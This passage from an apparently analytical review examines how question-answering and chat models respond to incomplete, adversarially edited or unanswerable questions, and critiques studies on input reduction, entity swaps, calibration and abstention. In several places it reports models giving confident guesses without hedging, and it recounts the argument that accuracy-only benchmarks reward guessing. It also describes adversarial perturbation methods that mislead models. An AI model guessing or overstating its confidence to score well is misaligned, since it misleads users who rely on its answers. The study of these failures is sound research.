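The question "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?", which was originally about the United States, is valid, but "Who built the monks?" makes no sense. Replacing "annual" with "every year" in a question about fees did not change the correct answer, so the model's repeated answer was correct. The search favors such harmless replacements because it selects swaps that keep the probability high.

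Counting only valid swaps nearly closes the gap between the two kinds of swap. Part-of-speech swaps succeed on 95% of the questions, but only 51% of those successes are valid, which leaves about 48% of the questions. Named-entity swaps succeed on 54.7%, and 84% of those successes are valid, which leaves about 46%. Both estimates are rough, because each check covered only 100 examples and the search stopped at its first success, even if a later one would have been valid.

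Excluding only the questions whose correct answer didn't change would give much higher figures, 81% for part-of-speech swaps and 52% for named entities. But then we would have to say what a model should do with "Who built the monks?", and the objection to word salad would apply again. The named-entity results are therefore the better evidence. Even some of the valid questions are strange, such as one about what percentage of Victorians are "Girlish", but a reader can see that the passage doesn't answer it. The model's old answer is wrong both for unanswerable questions and for those that need a different answer, but the check counts the two together, so we don't know how many were strictly unanswerable.

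Badly formed test items don't always make models look worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small language models on passages with a false entity swapped in. Excluding 26 badly formed swaps from a checked set of 200 slightly raised the rate at which models answered instead of abstaining, from 33.0% to 34.1%, possibly because the bad swaps were a little easier to notice.

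### Models that rely on a few question words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, approached the problem from the other side, by finding out which words models use and then changing the rest. They measured each word's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from an empty question to the full one and adds up the effect of each word along the way:

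contribution of word i = (x(i) − b(i)) · (average gradient of F with respect to word i between b and x)

Here x(i) and b(i) are the vectors for word i in the full and the empty question, F is the probability of the model's answer, and the dot denotes the same vector product as before. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the change in that probability from the empty question to the full one.

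One model that answers questions about pictures had an accuracy of 61.1%. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast they were speaking. Researchers then replaced the subjects of questions with nouns such as "tweet" and "childhood", and the model kept 75.6% of its originally correct answers. They had picked nouns to which the model consistently gave little weight, so other nouns might have changed more answers.

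The model also kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question. It kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, so most of what remained came from the picture and from how common certain answers are, and the word "color" added little.

The wording of a question does affect the model. Putting the empty phrase "in not a lot of words" in front of each question cut its accuracy to 35.5%, whereas "answer this" cut it only to 55.7%. The researchers had built the more harmful phrase from generic words that the model weighted heavily. The model was therefore too sensitive to some words and not sensitive enough to others. For a model that answers questions about tables, a few such phrases together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%.

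For SQuAD, Mudrakarta and colleagues changed the passages instead of the questions. They took 1,000 of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences and checked whether each contained the question's nouns and adjectives that most influenced the model's answer. Of the sentences missing such a word, 63% failed to mislead the model, compared with 40% of the rest. The model evidently relied on finding certain question words in the passage, but this is weaker evidence of undersensitivity than the picture results. None of these experiments measured confidence, and the picture model had to choose one of 3,000 common answers even when a question made no sense.

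### What a "no answer" option teaches

The "no answer" option does help. When Welbl and colleagues repeated their smallest named-entity search on the original SQuAD, it succeeded for 70% of the questions, compared with 34% on SQuAD 2.0. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model without the option has no correct response to an unanswerable question. Any probability that moves to "no answer" also makes a swap less likely to succeed, even if the model still gives its old answer. But a drop of about half is large enough to suggest that the extra questions taught the model something useful.

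Training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions didn't make the model check every part of a question. About a fifth of those questions contain a changed name, number or date, and replacing Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer is the same kind of change. But the workers who wrote them stayed close to the paragraph. A search through thousands of names can find questions unlike theirs, and the likelihood loss does little to control the model's confidence on those.

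Because the search selects failures, its results don't show how the model does on new unanswerable questions in general. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with simple questions that weren't chosen to fool the model. Each question asked about the time or place of an event and was paired with a single sentence. In the easy unanswerable cases, the sentence contained nothing of the right type. For example, "He was arrested for his crimes" gives no time for "When was the arrest?" In the hard cases, the sentence contained a time or place that belonged to something else.

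| Test questions | BERT Large trained on SQuAD 2.0 | First trained on MultiNLI, then on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.40 | 79.23 |
| New, answerable | 62.39 | 71.68 |
| New, unanswerable, easy | 28.46 | 75.61 |
| New, unanswerable, hard | 20.80 | 46.40 |

The figures are F1 scores, which for unanswerable questions equal the percentage on which the model abstains. The model abstained on only 28.46% of the easy questions, although they look much simpler than its training questions. A likely reason is that SQuAD 2.0's workers always had to include a plausible wrong answer, so the model rarely saw a question without one. The short passages may also have lowered its score, since its score on answerable questions fell too, but by much less.

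Training the model on MultiNLI beforehand helped a lot, even though MultiNLI is an entailment dataset with no questions. Its "neutral" label seems to matter, since the score on the easy questions reached only 47.15 when Sulem and colleagues merged "neutral" with "entailment". Examples in which one sentence doesn't settle whether another is true appear to help a model detect missing information in a different task. Even with this training, the model still failed on more than half of the hard questions.

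A model that can abstain may do so even when the passage contains the answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, added a sentence to each passage that repeated most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. The original answer was still in the passage, yet the F1 scores of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points. The models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions. Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and use only that sentence to judge whether the question has an answer.

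Jia and Liang had already found that such learning can be narrow. They retrained a model on passages containing their distracting sentences, which raised its F1 score on such passages from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

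SQuAD 2.0's workers had read the passage and deliberately wrote questions it could not answer. People who want to know something also ask other kinds of unanswerable question. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, from two datasets of more natural questions. For some, the answer was on another page that the search had failed to retrieve. Others had a false premise, or were so vague that the researchers could only guess what the person meant. Training a model to compare clear questions with passages does not supply the detail missing from a vague one. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 much newer language models on questions including underspecified ones and ones with false premises, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining.

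## Competing explanations of confident fragments

Researchers have offered three explanations for why models are confident on fragments such as "did". Feng and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates, meaning the models never learned to lower their confidence when an input stops making sense. If they are right, models' confidence on fragments should exceed their accuracy, and models with better uncertainty estimates should be less overconfident.

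Dataset artefacts may also explain confident fragments. Experiments with models that read only the hypothesis have shown that such artefacts exist. If a model keeps its answer because the remaining words match the writing habits of one group of crowd workers, then a model trained on questions that other people wrote for other purposes should not keep its answer on the same fragments.

*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) suggests that fragments may contain real signal that people can't read. If so, fragments should work for models trained on many different datasets, even though people do badly on them.

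These explanations can all be true at once. Artefacts and unreadable signal may each explain why a fragment still points to a particular answer, but neither determines how confident the model should be in that answer.

### Fragments from pretrained models

Longpre and colleagues ran input reduction on BERT and on XLNet, a larger pretrained model, using six datasets. The table gives the average number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) before and after reduction.

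| Dataset | Source of the questions | Whole question | BERT fragment | XLNet fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | Search logs | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | Jeopardy | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

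Earlier studies found pretrained models to be better calibrated, even on data from unfamiliar sources. Longpre and colleagues therefore expected BERT and XLNet to need longer, more readable fragments if poor calibration caused the confident predictions. But the two models' SQuAD fragments were hardly longer than those of the older DrQA reader, which averaged 2.04 tokens. BERT was also more confident on the fragment than on the whole SQuAD question in 85% of cases.

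They conclude that poor calibration doesn't explain the fragments. The results show that pretraining doesn't fix the problem, but they are weak evidence against the uncertainty explanation, since good calibration on whole questions may not carry over to fragments. Fragment length is also a poor indicator of confidence, because input reduction sets no minimum confidence. The 85% figure, which does concern confidence, is roughly what the uncertainty explanation predicts.

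### How the search affects confidence and accuracy

Even the 85% is hard to interpret, because the search favors deletions that keep the model confident in its answer to the whole question. Suppose that deleting any one word is equally likely to raise or lower this confidence, independently of the other words. A random deletion from a ten-word question would then raise it half the time. But for 99.9% of such questions (1 − 0.5¹⁰), at least one of the ten possible deletions would raise it, and the search favors those deletions.

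This effect probably doesn't account for the whole 85%. The search has fewer words to choose from as the question gets shorter, and it continues even when every remaining deletion would lower BERT's confidence. To find out how much the search contributes, one could delete the same number of words at random and measure how often BERT is more confident.

Expected calibration error can't reveal overconfidence on fragments produced by input reduction, because the reduction never changes the model's answers and so leaves its measured accuracy the same. Suppose a model answers 100 whole questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. It also counts as correct on 80 of the 100 fragments. If its confidence stays at 0.8, its calibration error on the fragments is zero. If its confidence falls to a more sensible 0.3, the error is 0.5. The measure therefore penalizes the model for becoming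 less confident when words are missing.

A fair test must delete words without using the model's output or the correct answer, for example at random or by word class. One can then compare the model's average confidence on the shortened questions with its accuracy on them. Because the deletions don't depend on the answer, this accuracy estimates how often the model can get the right answer from the remaining words, much as the ideal predictor averages over everything a fragment could have meant.

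The random deletions of Longpre and colleagues provide the accuracy half of such a test. The SQuAD-trained BERT scored 87.74 F1 on whole questions but only 26.42 on questions randomly cut to the length of its fragments. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, so at most about 26% of BERT's answers to the cut questions were exactly correct. If its average confidence on these questions was well above 0.26, it was overconfident. But they used the random deletions to compare accuracy and word overlap, not confidence.

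### Answers without a question

The most common SQuAD fragment was the empty string, at 40%. In these cases the model gave the same answer with no question, so cues in the question's wording cannot explain it. The model must have relied on the passage and on what it had learned about the kinds of things people ask.

High confidence on a fragment of a question can be reasonable if the passage has only one obvious answer. In one example, the passage describes a site with three cinemas and names one of them, the Classic, as the last surviving news cinema in the United Kingdom. The question asks for the name of the country's only remaining news cinema. The model answered "Classic" with a confidence of 0.57, and with 0.51 when the question was cut to the single word "news". A person could make the same guess from that word, so 0.51 isn't obviously too high.

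Most SQuAD passages, however, come with several questions, and without a question the model can give only one answer per passage. If a passage has five questions with five different answers, the empty string can preserve the model's answer to at most one. Someone who knew only that one of the five had been asked should be about 20% confident in any given answer. A rate of 40% would require many questions about the same passage to share an answer.

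The 40% is also hard to reconcile with the score on random deletions. Those questions had the same lengths as the fragments, so 40% should have been empty too. The model would have given its original answers to those. If its accuracy on them was typical, they alone would have contributed about 35 points of F1 (0.4 × 87.74), more than the 26.42 it scored in total. Perhaps the random versions always kept at least one word, or the 40% applies to a different model. Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model also did badly on SQuAD, which suggests that the question is usually necessary.

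### Do the fragments depend on one dataset?

If fragments were accidents of a single training run, retraining the model should produce different ones. Longpre and colleagues tested this by measuring how many words two fragments of the same question have in common:

similarity = sum over words of (smaller count) / sum over words of (larger count)

For example, "Who the defeat the" and "Who defeat" share two words. Adding up the larger of each word's counts in the two fragments gives four, because "the" occurs twice, so the similarity is two out of four, or 50%.

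One experiment compared, in pairs, the fragments from ten SQuAD models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The average similarity was 57.1%, and 33.6% of the fragments were identical. For random deletions, the figures were 13.8% and 0.9%. The choice of words is therefore largely systematic, which weakens any explanation that relies only on random initial weights.

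The fragments were less similar between different kinds of model. The similarity was 29.8% between BERT and XLNet, 32.1% between BERT and DrQA, and 26.0% between XLNet and DrQA, compared with 12.6% to 14.2% for random deletions. More than half of the similarity above chance disappears when the type of model changes, although Longpre and colleagues describe the fragments as invariant to it. The remaining similarity doesn't rule out artefacts, since models trained on the same questions can learn the same artefacts.

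Comparing models trained on different datasets is a better test of the artefact explanation. Among BERT models trained on SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions, average similarity ranged from 30.6% to 40.3%, depending on which dataset the questions came from, compared with 7.7% to 19.4% for the random baselines. The exception was SearchQA, on whose questions BERT models trained on the other five datasets had an average similarity of 16.0% to the SearchQA model, compared with 11.6% for random deletions. For XLNet models trained on SQuAD and SearchQA, similarity was below the random baseline (22.7% against 26.3%).

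Two models can keep different words from the same question and still answer correctly from each other's fragments. To test this, the researchers gave fragments made by a model trained on one dataset to models trained on the others. The table shows the F1 scores of BERT models on SQuAD questions. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the fragments' gain over random deletions as a share of the whole questions' gain.

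| Training data of the tested model | Whole questions | Fragments | Random deletions | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.74 | 87.74 | 26.42 | 100% |
| NewsQA | 78.16 | 61.32 | 22.78 | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 75.28 | 55.15 | 23.28 | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 71.52 | 49.52 | 21.09 | 56% |
| TriviaQA | 54.64 | 34.25 | 15.21 | 48% |
| SearchQA | 40.25 | 24.84 | 11.92 | 46% |

The SQuAD model made the fragments, so its 100% is guaranteed, but the other results are evidence of transfer. Across all the datasets, fragments closed an average of 46.6% of the gap. Even the NewsQA model lost 17 points on fragments, so Longpre and colleagues overstate the result when they say at one point that models from other domains perform nearly as well on fragments as on full inputs.

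Because the fragments transfer across datasets, they are unlikely to work mainly because of habits peculiar to SQuAD's crowd workers. But the datasets may share other artefacts. Longpre and colleagues took all six from a collection that contains only answerable questions, so every model could learn to pick a likely span without checking it, and this shortcut would transfer well.

The search also gives the fragments an advantage in transfer tests, because it kept words that preserved the SQuAD model's answer, which was usually correct. Another model that responds to those words in the same way will be correct in the same cases, whether or not the words justify the answer. Transfer therefore shows that the models have something in common, which could be a mistake about how much evidence a word provides.

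### Signal that people cannot read

Longpre and colleagues also asked people to answer SQuAD questions, using 100 examples of each kind.

| Question shown | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 91.2 | 82.3% |
| BERT fragment | 41.6 | 32.0% |
| XLNet fragment | 37.6 | 26.0% |
| Random deletion | 26.5 | 17.0% |

People scored 15 points higher in exact match on BERT's fragments than on random deletions. With 100 examples of each, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 9-point difference for XLNet could be due to chance.

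The researchers conclude that BERT's and XLNet's fragments are no easier for people to interpret than DrQA's. But they mistakenly list the human score on DrQA's fragments, taken from Feng and colleagues, as an exact match of 31.7%, when the original figure of 31.72 is an F1 score. On F1, people scored about 10 points higher on BERT's fragments than on DrQA's. Some of that difference comes from the readers, because Feng and colleagues' workers also scored lower on whole questions (80.58 against 91.2). People's score on fragments was 39% of their score on whole questions for DrQA, 41% for XLNet and 46% for BERT. So the conclusion seems about right for XLNet and doubtful for BERT.

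Fragments selected by a BERT model closed 23% of the gap between random deletions and whole questions for people, and 46% to 70% for the BERT models trained on other datasets. This difference is the strongest support for the idea that fragments contain signal people can't read. However, because a BERT model selected the words, they may suit tendencies that BERT models share without being good evidence for the answer.

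Longpre and colleagues also point out that penalizing confidence on fragments slightly reduced average accuracy on other datasets, although the effect varied a lot. One would expect such a drop if the penalty removed useful signal. But that signal might justify only part of the confidence. For example, a word might raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5 while the model's confidence is 0.9.

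### The parallel with image classifiers

The idea of real but unreadable signal comes from research on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. For two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

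A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most harmful small change allowed to each image. Useful features that are not robust help the classifier on ordinary images, but an adversary can change an image so that these features mislead it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a different class, and relabeled the image with that class. To a person, an image of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabeled images and tested it on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when they picked the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they always replaced a given class with the same other class. In the second case, everything a person can see in the training images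 points to the wrong label, but accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the classifier must have learned from patterns that people don't see.

This experiment is stronger than the transfer test for fragments because it trains a new model on the hidden patterns and tests it on normal inputs. The equivalent experiment for text would train a model only on fragments and test it on whole questions.

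Predictive features also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular model's weights. Predictive features can also be artefacts of the dataset, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features of this kind from those linked to meaningful patterns. So evidence that a hidden pattern is predictive doesn't by itself show whether it is an artefact or a signal we would want a model to use.

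Carter and colleagues' image experiments are closer to input reduction because they remove information instead of altering it. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that best preserved a classifier's prediction. Three types of classifier were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident on these pixels than on the full images, while people recognized only 19.2% of the reduced images. A 20-layer network trained from scratch on images reduced this way correctly classified 92.49% of test images reduced the same way, close to the 92.52% for a network trained and tested on full images.

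Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical patterns and that the high confidence isn't just poor calibration. But they used the original classifier's prediction to choose which pixels to keep, in both training and test images, so a new network may have learned to infer that prediction from which pixels remained. Their control experiment avoids this problem by keeping a random 5% of the pixels. A network trained and tested on those pixels reached 50.25% accuracy, five times the rate expected from guessing. A few pixels therefore do contain a lot of real signal, though apparently much less than the 92.49% suggests.

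Another result fits the parallel with text less well. One 18-layer network classified 94.8% of its own reduced images correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, got only 25.8% of those images right. The text fragments transferred much better between models without retraining. Their success may depend less on the details of one model's weights, perhaps because a word left in a question has much the same meaning for every model that has learned the language.

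### Tests on larger models

Research on larger language models has come closer to a fair test, although some of it has the same selection problem as input reduction. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened prompts as far as they could without changing the output. The average cuts were 85.8% and 79.1% for two models with 70 billion or more parameters, compared with 51.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that size is the main factor, but the average cut for a 24-billion-parameter model was even smaller, at 44.1%. Because they kept only deletions that preserved the output, the result can't show how these models respond to missing information in general.

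In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted words by part of speech, without looking at any model's output. They used questions from five datasets and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest level removed words such as "the", "of" and "must". The next kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, the third also removed the verbs, and the last kept at most fifteen of the remaining words. Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in places to single digits. So the models' answers depended heavily on the deleted words, but Adeyemi and colleagues didn't measure confidence. They also reduced the maximum reply length from 400 tokens to 20 across the levels, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy, especially on math problems that need several steps.

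*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence using 243 trivia questions, each made up of clues that get easier and are revealed in a fixed order. In live matches against human teams, a model answered as soon as its confidence passed a set threshold. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B were all overconfident when they had seen few clues. In one match, GPT-4o answered "Rodin statues" too soon, while a human team waited for more clues and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits".

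This supports the uncertainty explanation, but the questions were also selected in a way that may exaggerate overconfidence. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and were told to keep them wrong until near the end, and the researchers welcomed clues that produced confident wrong guesses. Unlike input reduction, which selects inputs on which a model keeps its answer, this procedure selects inputs on which a related model fails. Each clue was also supposed to identify the answer uniquely, so the early clues were difficult but not strictly incomplete.

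*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares confidence with accuracy at each stage as a model receives more information. Self-consistency, which is based on how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, was usually the best-calibrated measure. Larger models were more accurate, and their confidence rose more reliably as they received more information, but they weren't consistently better calibrated. A model can thus be less confident when information is missing and still have the wrong level of confidence.

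Recent models aren't always overconfident when they lack information. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), models tended to report 25% confidence on unknowable questions, the benchmark's level for "I don't know", even though they were right far more often than that. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on these questions, as was the human tester. This is evidence against a general inability to express uncertainty, at least in models that state their confidence in words or numbers. But one model that was slightly underconfident on unknowable questions was severely overconfident on questions about spatial relations and looking up words, so it could report low confidence but didn't always do so when it should have.

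## How language models answer underspecified questions

A chat model writes free text, so unlike the DrQA reader, it doesn't have to pick an answer. If it is asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" and names a tribe, the reason can't be that it had no alternative.

### Three ways to read a chat model's confidence

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step a softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses maximum likelihood, with the next token of an existing text as the correct label. In the typical sequence that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, train it on human feedback to satisfy users better, and, more recently, reward it for answers that a program can verify. This last reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it does nothing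 to keep the model's probabilities calibrated to its chance of being right.

A language model's token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. They are easy to use when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and its probability is spread over all of them. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, so it may not match the token probabilities. They can also look for unprompted hedges such as "I think" or "might".

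A language model's reply may not show the uncertainty in its token probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name a tribe gives "Apache" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest over many other tribes. If the software always picks the most probable token, the reply is "Apache", just as it would be at a probability of 0.99.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, then

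expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of an abstention = 0

Guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the expected score of a guess becomes

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table applies this to two guesses, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance. Abstaining always scores 0.

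| Penalty for an error | Guess only if p is above | Expected score at p = 0.3 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

On the exam, a request for clarification counts as an abstention and scores zero, so the best strategy for "Of which tribe was this chief?" is to name the tribe of whichever chief seems most likely. Outside the exam, the user has to send one more message if the model asks which chief is meant, but the answer is nearly always better.

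Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little. They argue that evaluation scores shape models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. To show how this could discourage caution, they had four models answer the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model then answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a one-point penalty.

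| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

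The argument that scoring by accuracy favors guessing is convincing, but it is less clear how much of models' actual behavior it explains. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions and GPT-5 on about 7%, although both companies face the same leaderboards. The models were also not cautious enough when the question stated the penalty. With an effective penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Models that knew how likely they were to be right would have abstained more, so these models also misjudged their chances.

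SimpleQA's questions are complete, but the models lack the facts needed to answer them. The same is true of the birthday questions in Kalai and colleagues' analysis of pretraining, which concludes that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One of their examples is closer to an underspecified question. In November 2025 they asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for, without any context. All three gave wrong answers without asking where the user had seen the abbreviation, although GPT-5 first noted that the meaning depends on context.

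### The same question with and without its referent

Sadi and colleagues tested how models respond to questions with the referent (the person or thing the question is about) removed. They used 142 factual questions: 78 on general knowledge (trivia and school geography) and 64 on specialist topics, mostly medicine or common misconceptions. In May 2026, five open-weight models answered each question with and without its referent, producing 1,420 replies. The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before scoring any replies.

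In the table, the error rates are shares of the answers that each model attempted.

| Model | Asked or declined, referent missing | Error rate, complete | Error rate, referent missing | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
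| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. In 469 cases, the same model answered both versions of a question. Its answer went from right to wrong in 97 of these cases and from wrong to right in 20, a net drop in accuracy of 16 percentage points. This paired comparison rules out the possibility that the error rate rose simply because the models asked about the easy questions and answered the hard ones.

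Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all replies, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because clarification requests replaced some of the answers. Correct answers fell more, from 59.9% to 31.8%, so when users left out the referent, any answer they received would have been less likely to be correct.

An answer counts as wrong here if it doesn't match the key for the original question. A model that took "this chief" to be Sitting Bull and named his tribe correctly would still be marked wrong. Conversely, nearly half of the attempted answers to incomplete questions matched the key, which suggests that many of these questions still contained enough information to identify the answer. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortened versions constrain the answer strongly and others hardly at all.

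### Whether the wording reveals a guess

Raters sorted the answers into three levels by their wording. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think", and "assertive" ones contained words such as "definitely". The middle level covered plain statements and weaker qualifications such as "likely" or "generally". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, but 73.2% were at the middle level, so 75.3% in total contained no clear warning that they might be wrong.

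Sadi and colleagues used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones. In this case, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.56, partly because most answers were at the middle level of certainty, which made most comparisons ties. Hedging was still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

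The models hedged more often when questions were incomplete. Hedging on correct answers doubled, from 8.2% for complete questions to 16.4% for incomplete ones. Hedging on wrong answers rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighting these rates by the number of right and wrong answers gives overall hedging rates of about 14% for complete questions and 22% for incomplete ones. Sadi and colleagues compare only the wrong answers, so their conclusion that a missing referent leaves verbal uncertainty unchanged is too strong. Still, the models mentioned the missing context or said which referent they had assumed in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

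Fourteen of the questions were accidentally incomplete even in their supposedly complete versions. They came from multiple-choice exams and asked, for example, which "of the following" was correct, but the models never saw the options. The models abstained in at most 9 of 70 replies to those versions, and 91.8% of their answers were counted as wrong, though some may have been true statements that weren't among the original options. These questions don't explain the main result, because the error rate on the remaining questions still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the referent was missing.

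The clarification rate depends entirely on a correction that the researchers made after scoring. Their two raters agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels that both assigned, but both had broken the scoring rules by marking requests for clarification, the best response to an incomplete question, as wrong answers. In an AI-assisted audit, the researchers changed 247 labels to abstentions, 238 of them on incomplete questions. The only other abstention on an incomplete question was an empty reply. The correction seems right, since a reply that only asks which team the user means isn't a wrong answer. The released data list every changed label.

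Raters could tell from the wording which version of a question they were scoring. They agreed poorly on hedging at first, but agreed perfectly after re-reading the definitions and scoring it again. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, under an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedging and asking for clarification.

### Medical questions without a correct option

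Sadi and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and didn't ask for percentages. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) collected both where they could, using 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a dataset of Indian medical entrance exam questions. In one test, they added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as an error.

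The table gives average stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, reported as a share of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Confidence, original options | Confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
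| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, yet it made less than half as many confident errors because it lowered its stated confidence more. Ranking the two by abstention alone would put GPT-4o ahead. The two small open-weight models became more confident when the correct option was removed.

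The study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues is weaker evidence about incomplete input than its subtitle's mention of missing clinical information suggests. The researchers removed the correct answer from the options but no facts about the patient. A doctor who knew the answer would say that none of the options was right, which is different from saying there was insufficient information. The warnings didn't remove any information either. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the models had no reason to become less confident, although the researchers count their steady confidence as a failure.

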